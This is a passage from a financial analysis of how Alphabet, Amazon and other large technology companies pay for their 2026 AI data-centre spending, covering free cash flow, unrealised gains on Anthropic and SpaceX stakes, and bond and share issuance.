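A delay alone would cause only a temporary shortfall. If a company opened one data centre and started another every year, revenue from the older ones would soon pay for the new ones. The shortfall lasts as long as each year's new projects are much bigger than the previous year's.

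Suppose a data centre costs $10bn. The company pays $4bn for the building in the first year and $6bn for servers in the second. The site opens halfway through the second year and then brings in $3bn a year in cash, after electricity and wages. The building lasts forty years and the servers six, so depreciation is $1.1bn a year and pre-tax profit is $1.9bn. The company reports a profit on the site from the day it opens, but doesn't recover the $10bn until late in the fifth year.

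Now suppose that the company doubles the number of sites it starts each year, from one to eight, and then stops:

| Year | Sites started | Sites open at year-end | Pre-tax profit, $bn | Free cash flow, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | −22.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 9.5 | −41.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 20.9 | −15.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 28.5 | +45.0 |

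Free cash flow gets worse for four years even though every site succeeds, and it recovers only after the company stops starting new sites. Amazon's management described the early part of this pattern in April, when it warned that capital expenditure was growing faster than revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

The example depends on the $3bn. If the last eight sites opened to half the expected demand, the company's free cash flow through year four would be the same, because none of them would have opened yet. By the time the weak demand became apparent, the company would have spent $32bn on the buildings and ordered most of the servers. The delay before sites open can make healthy growth look alarming, but it can also hide a mistake for a couple of years.

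### The forecasts

Alphabet and Amazon both raised their forecasts for 2026 by about $20bn during the year, and both expect to spend more in 2027.

| Capital expenditure, $bn | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 91.4 | 128.3 |
| 2026, forecast in February | 175–185 | about 200 |
| 2026, latest forecast | 195–205 | about 220 |
| January–September 2026, actual | 132.0 | 172.2 |
| July–September 2026, actual | 51.4 | 75.9 |
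| **October–December 2026, implied** | **63–73** | **about 48** |
| 2027, forecast | 300 or more | well above 2026, no figure given |

The implied figures are the latest forecasts minus the spending so far. For Amazon, this works only if the forecast and the spending are measured the same way. They appear to be, because Jassy called the $220bn "cash CapEx", and MarketBeat's first-quarter figure for cash capex, $43.2bn, matches the measure in the table, which is Amazon's purchases after sale proceeds and incentives.

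The two companies' plans imply opposite changes in fourth-quarter spending. Alphabet would have to raise its spending by $11.6bn from the third quarter to reach the bottom of its range. Its largest increase in the previous three quarters was $9.2bn. It may do this without building faster, by paying more of its outstanding equipment bills. But a total near $195bn looks easier to reach than one near $205bn.

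#### Amazon's missing $28bn

A $28bn fall from one quarter to the next is odd for a company that is short of capacity and plans to spend much more the following year. The company also kept the forecast on 29 October, four weeks into the fourth quarter, when it presumably had a good idea of the bills it was about to pay.

The simplest explanation is the timing of payments, which probably also raised third-quarter spending. The third and fourth quarters together would come to about $124bn, an average of $62bn each. Amazon spent $43bn in the first quarter and $53bn in the second, so spending $62bn in each of the next two would continue the rise and then level off. Amazon would only have had to pay about $14bn of invoices in the third quarter instead of the fourth to produce the actual pattern. That is less than the increase in its unpaid equipment bills over the first half of the year.

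This evidence is circumstantial. If the explanation is right, Amazon's accounts should show that the amount it owed for equipment fell, or at least grew much more slowly, in the third quarter.

The forecast may also be too low. If Amazon spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year would be $248bn, far too high to count as "approximately" $220bn. Even if Amazon exceeded the forecast by $10bn, its fourth-quarter spending would be well below the third quarter's. Either way, a low figure for the fourth quarter would be weak evidence that Amazon had begun to slow its construction.

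#### What 2027 would require

Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to rise to $300bn in 2027, Gerut reported. That is 50% more than the midpoint of its forecast range for 2026 and more than three times what it spent in 2025. Alphabet's operations generated about $179bn in cash in the twelve months to September 2026, which would have to grow by about two thirds to cover $300bn of capital expenditure without other funding. Finance chief Anat Ashkenazi has promised more detail on the 2027 spending with the fourth-quarter results.

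Amazon would be closer to breaking even if it held capital expenditure at $220bn, but it doesn't plan to. Even that amount would exceed its operating cash flow over the latest twelve months by $52bn. If capital expenditure rose by a quarter, to $275bn, operating cash flow would have to grow by 63% for Amazon to break even, compared with growth of 29% in the year to September.

The companies can change these plans. They can delay a building they haven't started far more easily than cancel servers they have already ordered. But both raised their 2026 forecasts after the year had begun, so the early figures for 2027 may be too low as well.

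### Microsoft, Meta and Oracle

Three other large American companies are building data centres for AI on a similar scale relative to their size. Microsoft and Oracle are cloud providers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds mainly for its own use. The companies' published accounts for 2025, before the steepest part of the increase, show how much room each had to spend more:

| 2025, $bn | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Capex as a share of operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
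|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 160.5 | 83.1 | 52% | +77.4 |
| Alphabet | 164.7 | 91.4 | 56% | +73.3 |
| Meta | 115.8 | 72.2 | 62% | +43.6 |
| Amazon | 139.5 | 128.3 | 92% | +11.2 |
| Oracle (year to November) | 22.3 | 35.5 | 159% | −13.2 |

The order in the table has little to do with how much each company spent. Oracle spent less than half as much as any of the others, but was the only one with negative free cash flow. Its older software business is profitable but much smaller than the data-centre contracts the company took on. In December 2025 Oracle raised its spending forecast for the financial year ending in May 2026 to about $50bn, more than twice its yearly operating cash flow.

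Microsoft and Meta could more easily cover their spending with their own cash because software subscriptions and advertising bring in a lot of cash and need few warehouses or delivery vans. Amazon's retail business needs both. Amazon's sales were more than twice Microsoft's in 2025, but its operations produced less cash.

This kind of advantage can disappear quickly, as it did at Alphabet. Alphabet's business resembles Meta's and Microsoft's more than Amazon's, and in 2025 its free cash flow was close to Microsoft's. Its capital expenditure then rose from 56% of operating cash flow in 2025 to 121% in the third quarter of 2026, while its search business kept growing. Whether a company in this group has positive or negative free cash flow depends mostly on how far its spending has risen relative to the cash it had at the start.

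Accounting also makes Microsoft's spending look somewhat lower, because it gets some of its capacity through finance leases, which its cash purchases of equipment leave out. In the last quarter of 2025, it reported capital expenditure of $37.5bn with those leases and $29.9bn without them. Meta's figure in the table includes the principal it repays on such leases, but not the full value of new ones.

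Microsoft has since cut its spending forecast by 3%, from $175bn to $170bn, which is still more than its operations brought in during 2025. Meta began 2026 with a forecast of $115bn to $135bn, compared with $115.8bn of operating cash flow in 2025. To keep free cash flow positive on those plans, both companies would need to bring in more cash from their businesses than in 2025 or lease more of their equipment.

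## How much profit is left without the unrealised gains?

Alphabet and Amazon both reported about twice as much profit in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Without the gains on their shareholdings, profit at each company grew by about a quarter. Most of the gains came from both companies' stakes in Anthropic and from Alphabet's stake in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which went public in June 2026.

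### How a shareholding gets its recorded value

Listed shares are easy to value. The owner multiplies the number of shares by the market price on the last day of the quarter, and any change in value since the previous quarter goes into profit.

A private company's shares have no daily price. American accounting rules let the owner of a small private stake keep the shares at cost under the "measurement alternative". The owner changes the recorded value if someone pays a different price for the same or similar shares in that company (an "observable transaction"), or if the owner decides that the shares have lost value and records an impairment.

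Suppose a company pays $1bn for 100 million shares in a private AI lab, or $10 each. Two years later, new investors pay the lab $25 a share. The company has not bought or sold any shares, but it now records its stake at $2.5bn and reports a $1.5bn gain. If the lab then struggles and nobody trades its shares, the stake stays at $2.5bn until the company judges it impaired and writes it down. The recorded value of private holdings therefore tends to jump at each funding round and stay the same in between.

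The price new investors pay for a company's shares isn't always right for its older shares. New investors often get better terms, such as being paid first if the company is sold, so Alphabet uses option-pricing models and similar methods to adjust for the difference. News reports usually multiply the newest price by the total number of shares without this adjustment, which can overstate what the older shares are worth.

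Alphabet measures "realised" gains from a stake's recorded value at the start of the quarter, not from what it originally paid. If it sold a stake at the value in its last accounts, it could collect billions in cash and report a realised gain of zero, because it would already have reported any profit as unrealised gains, possibly years earlier.

### Amazon's Anthropic notes and shares

Amazon has invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and through non-voting preferred shares. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) describes a purchase of preferred shares in the second quarter.

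Amazon applies the measurement alternative to the preferred shares, so their gains go into net income under "other income". It classifies the notes as available-for-sale debt securities. It estimates their fair value every quarter but records the changes in other comprehensive income, which is separate from net income. When notes convert into shares, the accumulated gain moves into net income.

In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded in that separate statement a gain of $42.0bn after tax, or $55.7bn before tax, on available-for-sale debt securities. This was on top of the $53.4bn of other income in its profit. Amazon doesn't name Anthropic on that line, but ordinary bonds can't explain the pre-tax gain, because it was larger than all the marketable securities Amazon owned ($44.8bn). The gain and the other income total about $109bn before tax. Alphabet's equity gains that quarter were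 $99.0bn, so Amazon probably had the larger paper gain, even though Alphabet reported about $50bn more net income.

Amazon records some gains in profit well after they occur. In the first quarter of 2026, it moved $4.5bn before tax from other comprehensive income into net income, presumably because notes had converted into shares. If the remaining notes converted at their June value, the same kind of transfer would add more than $55bn to Amazon's pre-tax profit, even if the investment had not risen in value that quarter.

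### Alphabet's second quarter of 2026, worked in full

Alphabet's record quarter shows how the adjustment works:

| Alphabet, April–June 2026 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Operating income | 40.8 |
| Unrealised gains on private holdings, net | 77.4 |
| Unrealised gains on listed and other holdings, net | 21.4 |
| Realised gains | 0.3 |
| Interest, currency and other items | −1.0 |
| **Pre-tax profit** | **138.8** |
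| Tax | −26.6 |
| **Net income** | **112.2** |

News reports gave the gain as either $99bn for shareholdings alone or $98bn after subtracting the $1.0bn of other items. Reports that deduct dividends on preferred shares give net income as $112.1bn.

Alphabet's net income included $99.0bn of equity gains, less the tax charged on them. At 21%, the federal rate for American companies, that tax is $20.8bn, so the gains added $78.2bn to net income. Subtracting the full $99.0bn would ignore the tax and understate the remaining profit at $13.2bn. Profit without the gains was $34.0bn, 25% more than a year earlier, while reported profit almost quadrupled.

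The result depends on the tax rate:

| Tax rate applied to the gains | Tax on the gains, $bn | Profit without equity gains, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| 19.1%, Alphabet's average rate for the quarter | 19.0 | 32.1 |
| 21%, the federal rate | 20.8 | 34.0 |
| 22.1%, implied by Alphabet's own figure | 21.9 | 35.1 |
| 25% | 24.8 | 37.9 |

Each percentage point in the tax rate changes the answer by about $1bn. Alphabet's own estimate is probably the best. *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company put the after-tax effect of the gains at $77.1bn, or $6.26 of its $9.11 in earnings per share. That implies a tax rate about one point above the federal rate, and state taxes may account for the difference. The calculations below use 21% for both companies so that they are comparable.

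### Both companies, quarter by quarter

| $bn | Alphabet: net income | Alphabet: pre-tax equity gains | Alphabet: profit without them | Amazon: net income | Amazon: pre-tax equity gains | Amazon: profit without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 34.5 | 9.8 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 2.7 | 15.0 |
| April–June 2025 | 28.2 | 1.3 | 27.2 | 18.2 | 1.1 | 17.3 |
| July–September 2025 | 35.0 | 10.7 | 26.5 | 21.2 | 9.5 | 13.7 |
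| **Nine months of 2025** | **97.7** | **21.8** | **80.5** | **56.5** | **13.4** | **45.9** |
| January–March 2026 | 62.6 | 36.9 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 112.2 | 99.0 | 34.0 | 62.6 | 53.4 | 20.4 |
| July–September 2026 | 26.5 | −8.7 | 33.3 | 20.7 | about 0 | 20.7 |
| **Nine months of 2026** | **201.2** | **127.3** | **100.7** | **113.6** | **70.2** | **58.1** |

Alphabet publishes its equity gains every quarter, so its columns are fairly reliable. Amazon's are rougher. For the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the table uses the Anthropic gain that Amazon disclosed. For the other quarters up to June 2026, it uses all of Amazon's "other income", which includes some unrelated items.

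The zero for Amazon's unrealised gains in the latest quarter is an inference. Operating income was $28.1bn, which would leave about $22bn after tax at 21%. Reported profit was slightly lower, which suggests that it didn't include a large gain.

#### Alphabet: higher than last year, flat since January

Alphabet's reported profit went from $62.6bn to $112.2bn to $26.5bn over three quarters. Without gains and losses on equity holdings, it was $33bn to $34bn in each quarter. The business earned no more in the third quarter than in the first, while its quarterly capital expenditure rose by 44%.

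Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported a 24% year-on-year fall in third-quarter net income and attributed it largely to the swing from investment gains to losses. That swing was worth $19.4bn before tax. Without those gains and losses, profit rose 26%, from $26.5bn to $33.3bn.

Fines make that growth look larger than it was. The 2025 quarter included the $3.5bn European fine, and Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that Alphabet's latest quarterly report included a $1.0bn charge for two newer European fines. If that whole charge fell in the third quarter, and if neither amount reduced Alphabet's tax, profit without equity gains or fines rose 14%, from $30.0bn to $34.3bn.

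#### Amazon: a weak quarter behind a good comparison

Amazon's net income fell slightly between the two third quarters, from $21.2bn to $20.7bn. Excluding the Anthropic gain, it rose by about half, from $13.7bn.

Amazon's earlier quarter was also unusually poor, because it included charges of $2.5bn for a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, and $1.8bn for redundancies. Without those charges, profit excluding equity gains would have been $17bn or $18bn that quarter, depending on how much of the cost was tax-deductible. The increase to $20.7bn would then be between 15% and 21%.

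The 21% tax rate may also be too low for Amazon. The company deducted 24.6% tax from the gain on its debt securities in the second quarter of 2026. If its equity gains were taxed at the same rate, profit without them was $22.4bn in the quarter instead of $20.4bn. The higher figure seems more plausible, because a 21% rate on the gains would mean that the rest of Amazon's profit was taxed at about 25%, compared with an average rate of 13% a year before.

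Even on the more generous figures, ordinary profit has risen much less than spending. Amazon's profit without equity gains grew by $12.2bn over nine months, while its capital expenditure for those months rose by more than $80bn. These amounts give a sense of scale but aren't directly comparable, because capital expenditure reduces profit gradually, through depreciation.

### Was it Anthropic or SpaceX?

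Neither Amazon nor Alphabet publishes a gain for each stake, so the split has to be inferred. This is simple for Amazon, which attributes its gains mainly to Anthropic. It is harder for Alphabet, which has large stakes in both investees.

#### The gain in the second quarter

The Associated Press attributed the gain to SpaceX in its headline, *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026). Roytburg named both SpaceX and Anthropic and wrote that the contribution of each was unclear. At first sight, Anthropic seems to have contributed more, because Alphabet's accounts show that $77.4bn of the gain came from private holdings and only $21.4bn from listed and other ones.

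SpaceX was private until it listed on 12 June, so any increase in its recorded value before then belongs in the line for private holdings.

Alphabet's notes to its accounts suggest that this amount was large. In the first half of 2026, the company recorded $114.2bn of upward revaluations on private holdings. But the running total for holdings still classed as private at the end of June rose by only $41.2bn, because revaluations worth $72.9bn had left the category. Alphabet sold few private holdings in that time, so SpaceX's listing must explain nearly all of the $72.9bn. Adding the $21.4bn gain on listed shares gives $94.3bn, close to the $94.1bn at which Alphabet valued its SpaceX stake at the end of June.

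Alphabet already valued its SpaceX stake at about $73bn in its accounts when SpaceX listed. Some of the increase in the stake's value came in earlier quarters, but the accounts don't show how much.

Alphabet's gain on Anthropic can also be estimated from Anthropic's valuation, which rose from $350bn to $965bn, according to Roytburg. In June, Alphabet still held private investments worth $87.9bn that it had revalued during the quarter. If all of these were in Anthropic and rose in proportion to its valuation, the gain was about $56bn. That is probably the maximum, since some of the increase in valuation came from money that new investors had just paid in. At least $43bn of the $99.0bn would then have come from SpaceX and everything else.

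On this estimate, the SpaceX and Anthropic stakes contributed similar amounts, with Anthropic perhaps contributing somewhat more, so the headline that credited SpaceX and the reading of the accounts that credited Anthropic would each be about half right.

#### The loss in the third quarter

凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report, linked the $8.7bn loss to Alphabet's stakes in both SpaceX and Anthropic. But finance chief Anat Ashkenazi told analysts it was "due primarily to unrealized loss from our investment in SpaceX", as quoted by Ehsan (2026) in *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*.

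A later filing can be used to check her statement. 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026) reports that Alphabet held 555.0 million SpaceX shares at the end of September. The price fell by $20 over the quarter, from $170.86 to $150.86, which is a loss of $11.1bn on that many shares.

SpaceX therefore accounts for more than the whole loss, so "primarily" was an understatement. Alphabet's other shareholdings, including Anthropic, must have gained a combined $2.4bn or so. Amazon's results also suggest that Anthropic had no large write-down, since one should have reduced Amazon's profit too, and there is no sign of that.

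### What are the stakes worth, and could the companies sell them?

#### SpaceX

At the end of September, Alphabet's SpaceX shares were worth $83.7bn. By 28 October, when the share price closed at $145.23, they were worth $80.6bn. Each $1 change in SpaceX's share price changes Alphabet's pre-tax profit by $555m.

In April, Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) estimated that Google's 6.11% stake would be worth $122bn if SpaceX reached a valuation of $2tn. At SpaceX's record closing price on 16 June, the number of shares Alphabet held in September would have been worth $117bn.

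Alphabet couldn't have sold most of its shares at that price. Early investors usually can't sell for some time after a company lists, which prevents them from all selling at once and pushing the price down. At the end of June, short-term restrictions covered $80.0bn of Alphabet's stake, and longer ones covered another $14.1bn until the third quarter of 2027. The restrictions don't lower the recorded value. Dividing the combined $94.1bn by the June share price gives 551 million shares, very close to the September count, so Alphabet valued the restricted shares at the full market price.

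The $242.5bn of "cash and marketable securities" that Alphabet held in June included $80.0bn of SpaceX shares under short-term restrictions, a third of the total. Without them, Alphabet had $162.5bn. SpaceX's listing had increased the total without bringing Alphabet any cash.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares are harder to value and sell. In June, Alphabet held $124.3bn of private shares under the measurement alternative, and said they consisted "primarily" of one private company, which must be Anthropic. If "primarily" means more than half, the stake was worth at least $62bn. A reasonable guess at its value is $87.9bn, the amount that Alphabet revalued in the quarter.

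Amazon's stake is probably larger. If nearly all of Amazon's roughly $109bn gain in the second quarter came from Anthropic, and the price rose as assumed above, the stake was worth about $170bn by the end of June. This rough estimate is compatible with Amazon's balance sheet, where "other assets", the line that includes private investments, rose from $122.6bn to $284.1bn in six months.

A private stake can't be sold on a public market, so the owner has to find buyers, often needs the company's consent, and may have to accept a discount. If a cloud provider sold a large part of its stake, it would also alarm other investors about the company, which is one of the provider's biggest customers.

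#### The tax that comes with a sale

Neither company owes tax on an unrealised gain until it sells the investment, so the deferred tax stays on its balance sheet as a liability. In the second quarter, Amazon recorded an income tax expense of $18.2bn but paid $2.7bn. Alphabet's deferred tax liability rose from $0.9bn at the end of 2025 to $22.8bn in June.

Alphabet would have to pay that liability if it sold the stake in SpaceX. If almost all of the stake's value is gain, as seems likely from the accounts, tax at 22% would be about $18bn of the $83.7bn, leaving about $65bn. Selling a large block could also push down the price, so $65bn is a somewhat optimistic estimate.

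#### If Anthropic joined the stock market

A listing would give Anthropic's shares a daily price, and the measurement alternative would no longer apply. Alphabet's and Amazon's profits would then move with that price every quarter. A 10% fall in an $88bn stake would cost Alphabet $8.8bn before tax, about the same as its third-quarter loss. Quarters with little gain or loss on Anthropic, like Amazon's latest, would become rare.

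If any of the Anthropic notes Amazon holds became ordinary shares in the listing, Amazon would also move the accumulated gains on them into net income. It could therefore report a very large profit that quarter even if the shares opened below Anthropic's last private valuation.

The owners could sell once restrictions like those on SpaceX shares had ended. Until then, the main visible effect would be on the balance sheet. Alphabet would move any Anthropic shares it expected to be able to sell within a year into marketable securities, as it did with most of its SpaceX shares, and its apparent savings would rise again.

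### Accounting noise, or money in reserve?

Gerut reported that the technology analyst Luke Lango called Alphabet's third-quarter loss "accounting noise" and argued that investors were selling the shares for the wrong reason. He has a point about the loss, which had nothing to do with search or cloud computing. But investors who ignore it as noise should also ignore the $99.0bn gain in the previous quarter.

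The loss accounts for $0.55 of the $0.89 a share by which Alphabet's earnings fell short of analysts' expectations. Ehsan calculated that without the loss, Alphabet earned about $2.67 a share, still $0.34 less than expected.

A sharper objection to the Anthropic gains is that when a cloud provider joins a funding round at a higher price, it helps to set the price at which it then records a gain. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant whom Roytburg quoted, found it "interesting" that the investors could influence the value of one of their own assets. The objection is weaker where outsiders put up most of the money on the same terms, and it doesn't apply to SpaceX, whose shares are priced on the open market.

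The unrealised gains still matter because the shares could be sold. Alphabet's free cash flow shortfall was $15.0bn over the second and third quarters combined, and the $65bn from its SpaceX stake would cover that more than four times. A company can also borrow against listed shares without selling them, although lenders advance only part of the shares' value and ask for more collateral if the price drops.

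But $65bn would pay for less than three months of the $300bn that Alphabet expects to spend in 2027. Although the gains make a default less likely, they don't show whether the ordinary business can sustain this level of capital expenditure year after year. Profit without equity gains is the better measure of that.

The reserve is also least reliable when the companies would need it most. If demand for AI fell, their new data centres would earn less and their free cash flow would worsen. Anthropic's shares would probably lose value at the same time, and SpaceX's might too, since it also develops AI models. Amazon and Alphabet would then be trying to sell their stakes while other investors were losing interest.

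## How are the companies paying for the gap?

Alphabet and Amazon are paying for the gap mostly by borrowing. Together they borrowed about $123bn in the first half of 2026, and Alphabet raised another $49.6bn by selling new shares. Much of this money paid for acquisitions and stakes in other companies, and Alphabet saved some of it.

### Sources and uses of cash

A sources-and-uses table shows all the cash a company took in and everything it did with that cash, so the two totals must match. This one uses the cash-flow statements of Alphabet and Amazon. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

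| January–June 2026, $bn | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 | 71.4 |
| New debt (long-term only for Amazon) | 56.2 | 67.0 |
| New shares | 49.6 | 0 |
| Stakes in subsidiaries sold to outsiders | 3.8 | 0 |
| Savings used | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Total sources** | **194.4** | **140.2** |
| Capital expenditure, net of sale proceeds and incentives at Amazon | 80.6 | 96.3 |
| Acquisitions and private investments, net | 54.1 | 39.8 |
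| Debt and lease principal repaid | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Net payments related to share awards | 12.1 | 0 |
| Dividends | 5.2 | 0 |
| Other | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Added to savings | 35.0 | 0 |
| **Total uses** | **194.4** | **140.2** |

Amazon's free cash flow shortfall of $24.9bn took only 37% of the long-term debt it raised. Acquisitions and investments took $39.8bn, or 59%. Without them, Amazon could have cut its borrowing by more than half.

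Cash from Alphabet's operations covered its capital expenditure in those six months, with $4.3bn left over. The company still raised $105.8bn from lenders and shareholders. About half of that went on acquisitions and private investments, the largest of which was Wiz, a cloud-security company that cost $29.5bn. A third of the money raised went into savings.

Alphabet's borrowing was probably at least partly related to data centres, since cash from bond sales and advertising ends up in the same accounts. If capital expenditure had stayed at its level of the first half of 2025, Alphabet would have had $41bn more, enough to buy Wiz without outside money.

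Rijo reported that in the third quarter Alphabet raised $28.7bn from notes and $12.4bn from shares, while its free cash flow shortfall was $9.1bn. Over the nine months to September, it raised roughly $147bn in outside financing, about thirty times its free cash flow shortfall of $4.8bn.

### Alphabet's bonds

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower usually pays fixed interest, called the coupon, and repays the principal on the maturity date. Alphabet calls its bonds "notes". Its long-term debt rose from $46.5bn to $98.2bn in the first half of 2026, and nearly all of the increase came from notes in six currencies:

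| Notes sold, January–June 2026 | Amount | Value in June, $bn | Average coupon | Average maturity | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20.0bn | 20.0 | 4.80% | 15 years | 2029–2066 |
| Euro | €9.0bn | 10.2 | 3.90% | 13 years | 2030–2063 |
| Sterling | £5.5bn | 7.3 | 5.31% | 31 years | 2029–2126 |
| Canadian dollar | C$8.5bn | 6.0 | 4.35% | 15 years | 2031–2056 |
| Swiss franc | CHF3.1bn | 3.8 | 1.06% | 10 years | 2029–2051 |
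| Japanese yen | ¥576.5bn | 3.6 | 2.65% | 8 years | 2029–2066 |
| **All** | | **50.8** | **4.2%** | **16 years** | |

These notes cost Alphabet about $2.1bn a year in interest. Their average maturity is far longer than the five or six years a server lasts. The long maturities protect Alphabet from having to refinance in a bad year, but it will still be paying for some of the notes after it has scrapped and replaced the servers they helped to buy.

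The sterling notes due in 2126 are the extreme case, paying 6.125% a year for a century. At that rate, £100 repaid in a hundred years is worth about 26p today, so nearly all of the notes' value to buyers comes from the yearly interest. That income suits pension funds and life insurers, whose own obligations run for decades. Investors are also relying on a company founded in 1998 to keep paying its debts into the 2120s.

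#### Why so many currencies

The 1.06% coupon on Alphabet's Swiss franc notes is low partly because Swiss interest rates are low, so it is weak evidence about Alphabet itself. Alphabet has to repay the notes in francs, and the debt will cost more in dollars if the franc rises against the dollar.

Alphabet can bear this currency risk better than most borrowers because about half of its revenue comes from outside the United States. At the end of June, it was using $23.8bn of its foreign-currency debt as a hedge for its foreign subsidiaries. If the euro falls, the subsidiaries are worth less in dollars, but Alphabet also owes less in dollars on its debt.

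Selling bonds in several markets also reaches more buyers. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company, and some buy only bonds in their home currency. Foreign-currency notes made up 45% of Alphabet's total debt in June.

#### Borrowing since June

Alphabet borrowed mostly in dollars again over the summer. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) reports that it sold $45bn of dollar notes and $35.8bn of foreign-currency notes in the first nine months of the year. Subtracting first-half sales leaves $25bn of dollar notes and $4bn of foreign-currency notes for the third quarter. These are face values, which is probably why they add up to slightly more than the $28.7bn that Alphabet received.

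On 2 November, Alphabet opened another euro bond sale, in seven parts with different terms. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet taps European debt markets for a €6 billion bond sale* (2026) gives the size as €6bn (about $6.8bn at June's exchange rate), though it relies on a social media post.

### Amazon's borrowing

Amazon raised $53.4bn of long-term debt between January and March and $13.6bn between April and June, compared with $0.7bn in the first half of 2025.

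The early borrowing left Amazon with $104.7bn of cash at the start of April, including some restricted cash. Over the next three months, it spent $24.4bn on acquisitions and investments and had a free cash flow shortfall of $7.7bn, and its cash fell to $80.9bn.

Amazon then needed another $33.5bn to cover its third-quarter shortfall. It held $123.0bn of cash and marketable securities in June, enough to cover this without a new bond sale, but doing so would have reduced the balance to about $90bn before any further investments.

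Amazon has fewer alternatives to borrowing than Alphabet had. It had no dividends or share buybacks to cut, since its cash-flow statement shows none in either year. It could still sell new shares, but it didn't in the first half of 2026.

### Alphabet's new shares

Alphabet (2026) told investors in June that it would pay for its investments "in a balanced way", through operating cash flow, debt and new shares. The announced share sale totalled $84.8bn, but Alphabet had received only $49.6bn by the end of that month:

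| Alphabet's share sales, $bn | Received by June | Received by September |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering of ordinary shares | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Sale to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Programme for gradual sales, up to $40bn | 0 | probably 12.4 |
| **Total** | **49.6** | **62.0** |

The difference comes mainly from the $40bn programme, under which Alphabet may sell shares over time. The remaining $44.8bn was for immediate sale, which is $4.8bn less than Alphabet received.

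The banks that run a public offering usually have an option to buy up to 15% more shares than first announced, which would explain the extra money. Without Berkshire's $10bn, the two immediate public sales came to $34.8bn, and adding 15% gives $40.0bn. Alphabet received $39.6bn from them, and fees could account for the difference.

#### Ordinary shares and Berkshire Hathaway

On 4 June, Alphabet sold about 58 million shares to the public, half of them voting Class A shares at about $355 each and half non-voting Class C shares at about $352. Berkshire Hathaway, the American insurance and investment group, bought another 28 million shares for $10bn the same day. Judging by the rounded share counts, it paid about the same price per share as the public.

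Together these sales increased the number of Alphabet shares by 0.7%. At about $353 a share, buyers paid roughly 32 times Alphabet's yearly profit, excluding equity gains and based on the second quarter. Existing shareholders therefore gave up about $3.10 of current yearly profit for every $100 raised. A dollar bond at 4.8% costs more than that at first, even after the tax deduction for interest, but its cost is fixed, whereas the new shareholders will also get part of any growth in profit.

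#### Stock that must convert

Alphabet's mandatory convertible preferred stock falls somewhere between a bond and a share. It pays a dividend of 6.25% a year and carries almost no voting rights until May 2029, when it turns into ordinary shares. Alphabet never repays the money in cash, and the number of ordinary shares it issues depends on the share price at the time.

For each $1,000 of the half that converts into Class A shares, a holder would receive:

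| Class A share price in May 2029 | Shares received | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 2.816 | $845 |
| $400 | 2.500 | $1,000 |
| $500 | 2.252 | $1,126 |

Holders bear the loss if the share price falls below about $355, the price in the June offering. They gain nothing if it rises by up to 25%, to about $444, but share in gains above that. In return, they receive a much higher dividend than ordinary shareholders.

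Alphabet has to issue fewer shares if its share price rises, but the arrangement is expensive in the meantime. Dividends on the $19.25bn of stock come to about $1.2bn a year, while interest on the same amount of dollar notes at 4.8% would be $0.9bn. Interest is also tax-deductible, unlike dividends. Alphabet can pay these dividends in shares to conserve cash.

It also paid banks $1.0bn for options that entitle it to receive some shares when the stock converts. The options limit the increase in the share count if the price rises, up to a cap of about $533 for Class A shares. The $49.6bn of proceeds is before deducting this payment.

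#### Selling gradually

Under the $40bn programme, banks can sell new Alphabet shares at the current market price, in amounts the company chooses. Alphabet intends to use the proceeds mainly to pay the tax on employees' share awards. The programme had raised nothing by the end of June.

Alphabet probably sold the third quarter's $12.4bn of shares through this programme, since the other sales had closed in June. That would leave about $27bn or $28bn still to sell. The $12.4bn is more than the $12.1bn of net payments for share awards in the whole first half, so Alphabet may have sold shares ahead of some of the tax bills.

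Alphabet had begun to spend a lot of cash on taxes tied to the shares it pays employees, even though paying in shares is supposed to save cash. The company is now selling more shares to recover that money.

#### The end of buybacks

Alphabet stopped buying back its own shares in 2026. In the first half of 2025, it paid shareholders $33.3bn through buybacks and dividends. In the first half of 2026, it took in $44.3bn from shareholders after paying dividends. That is a change of $77.6bn, more than the $51.6bn increase in long-term debt.

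Existing shareholders benefited from the timing of Alphabet's buybacks and share sales. Alphabet bought back 164 million shares in the first half of 2025 at an average of about $174 each. In June 2026, it raised $30.5bn by selling 86 million new ordinary shares, which would have cost about $15bn to buy back at the early 2025 price.

Alphabet still has its board's permission to buy back $69.5bn of shares. But it is still paying for part of its expansion by selling notes and new shares, so buybacks would add to the amount it needs to raise.

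### How heavy is the debt?

The simplest measure compares debt with the cash that a company's operations bring in each year:

| Alphabet | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, including the part due within a year, $bn | 48.5 | 100.2 | 127 |
| Operating cash flow, trailing twelve months, $bn | 164.7 | 185.7 | 179.5 |
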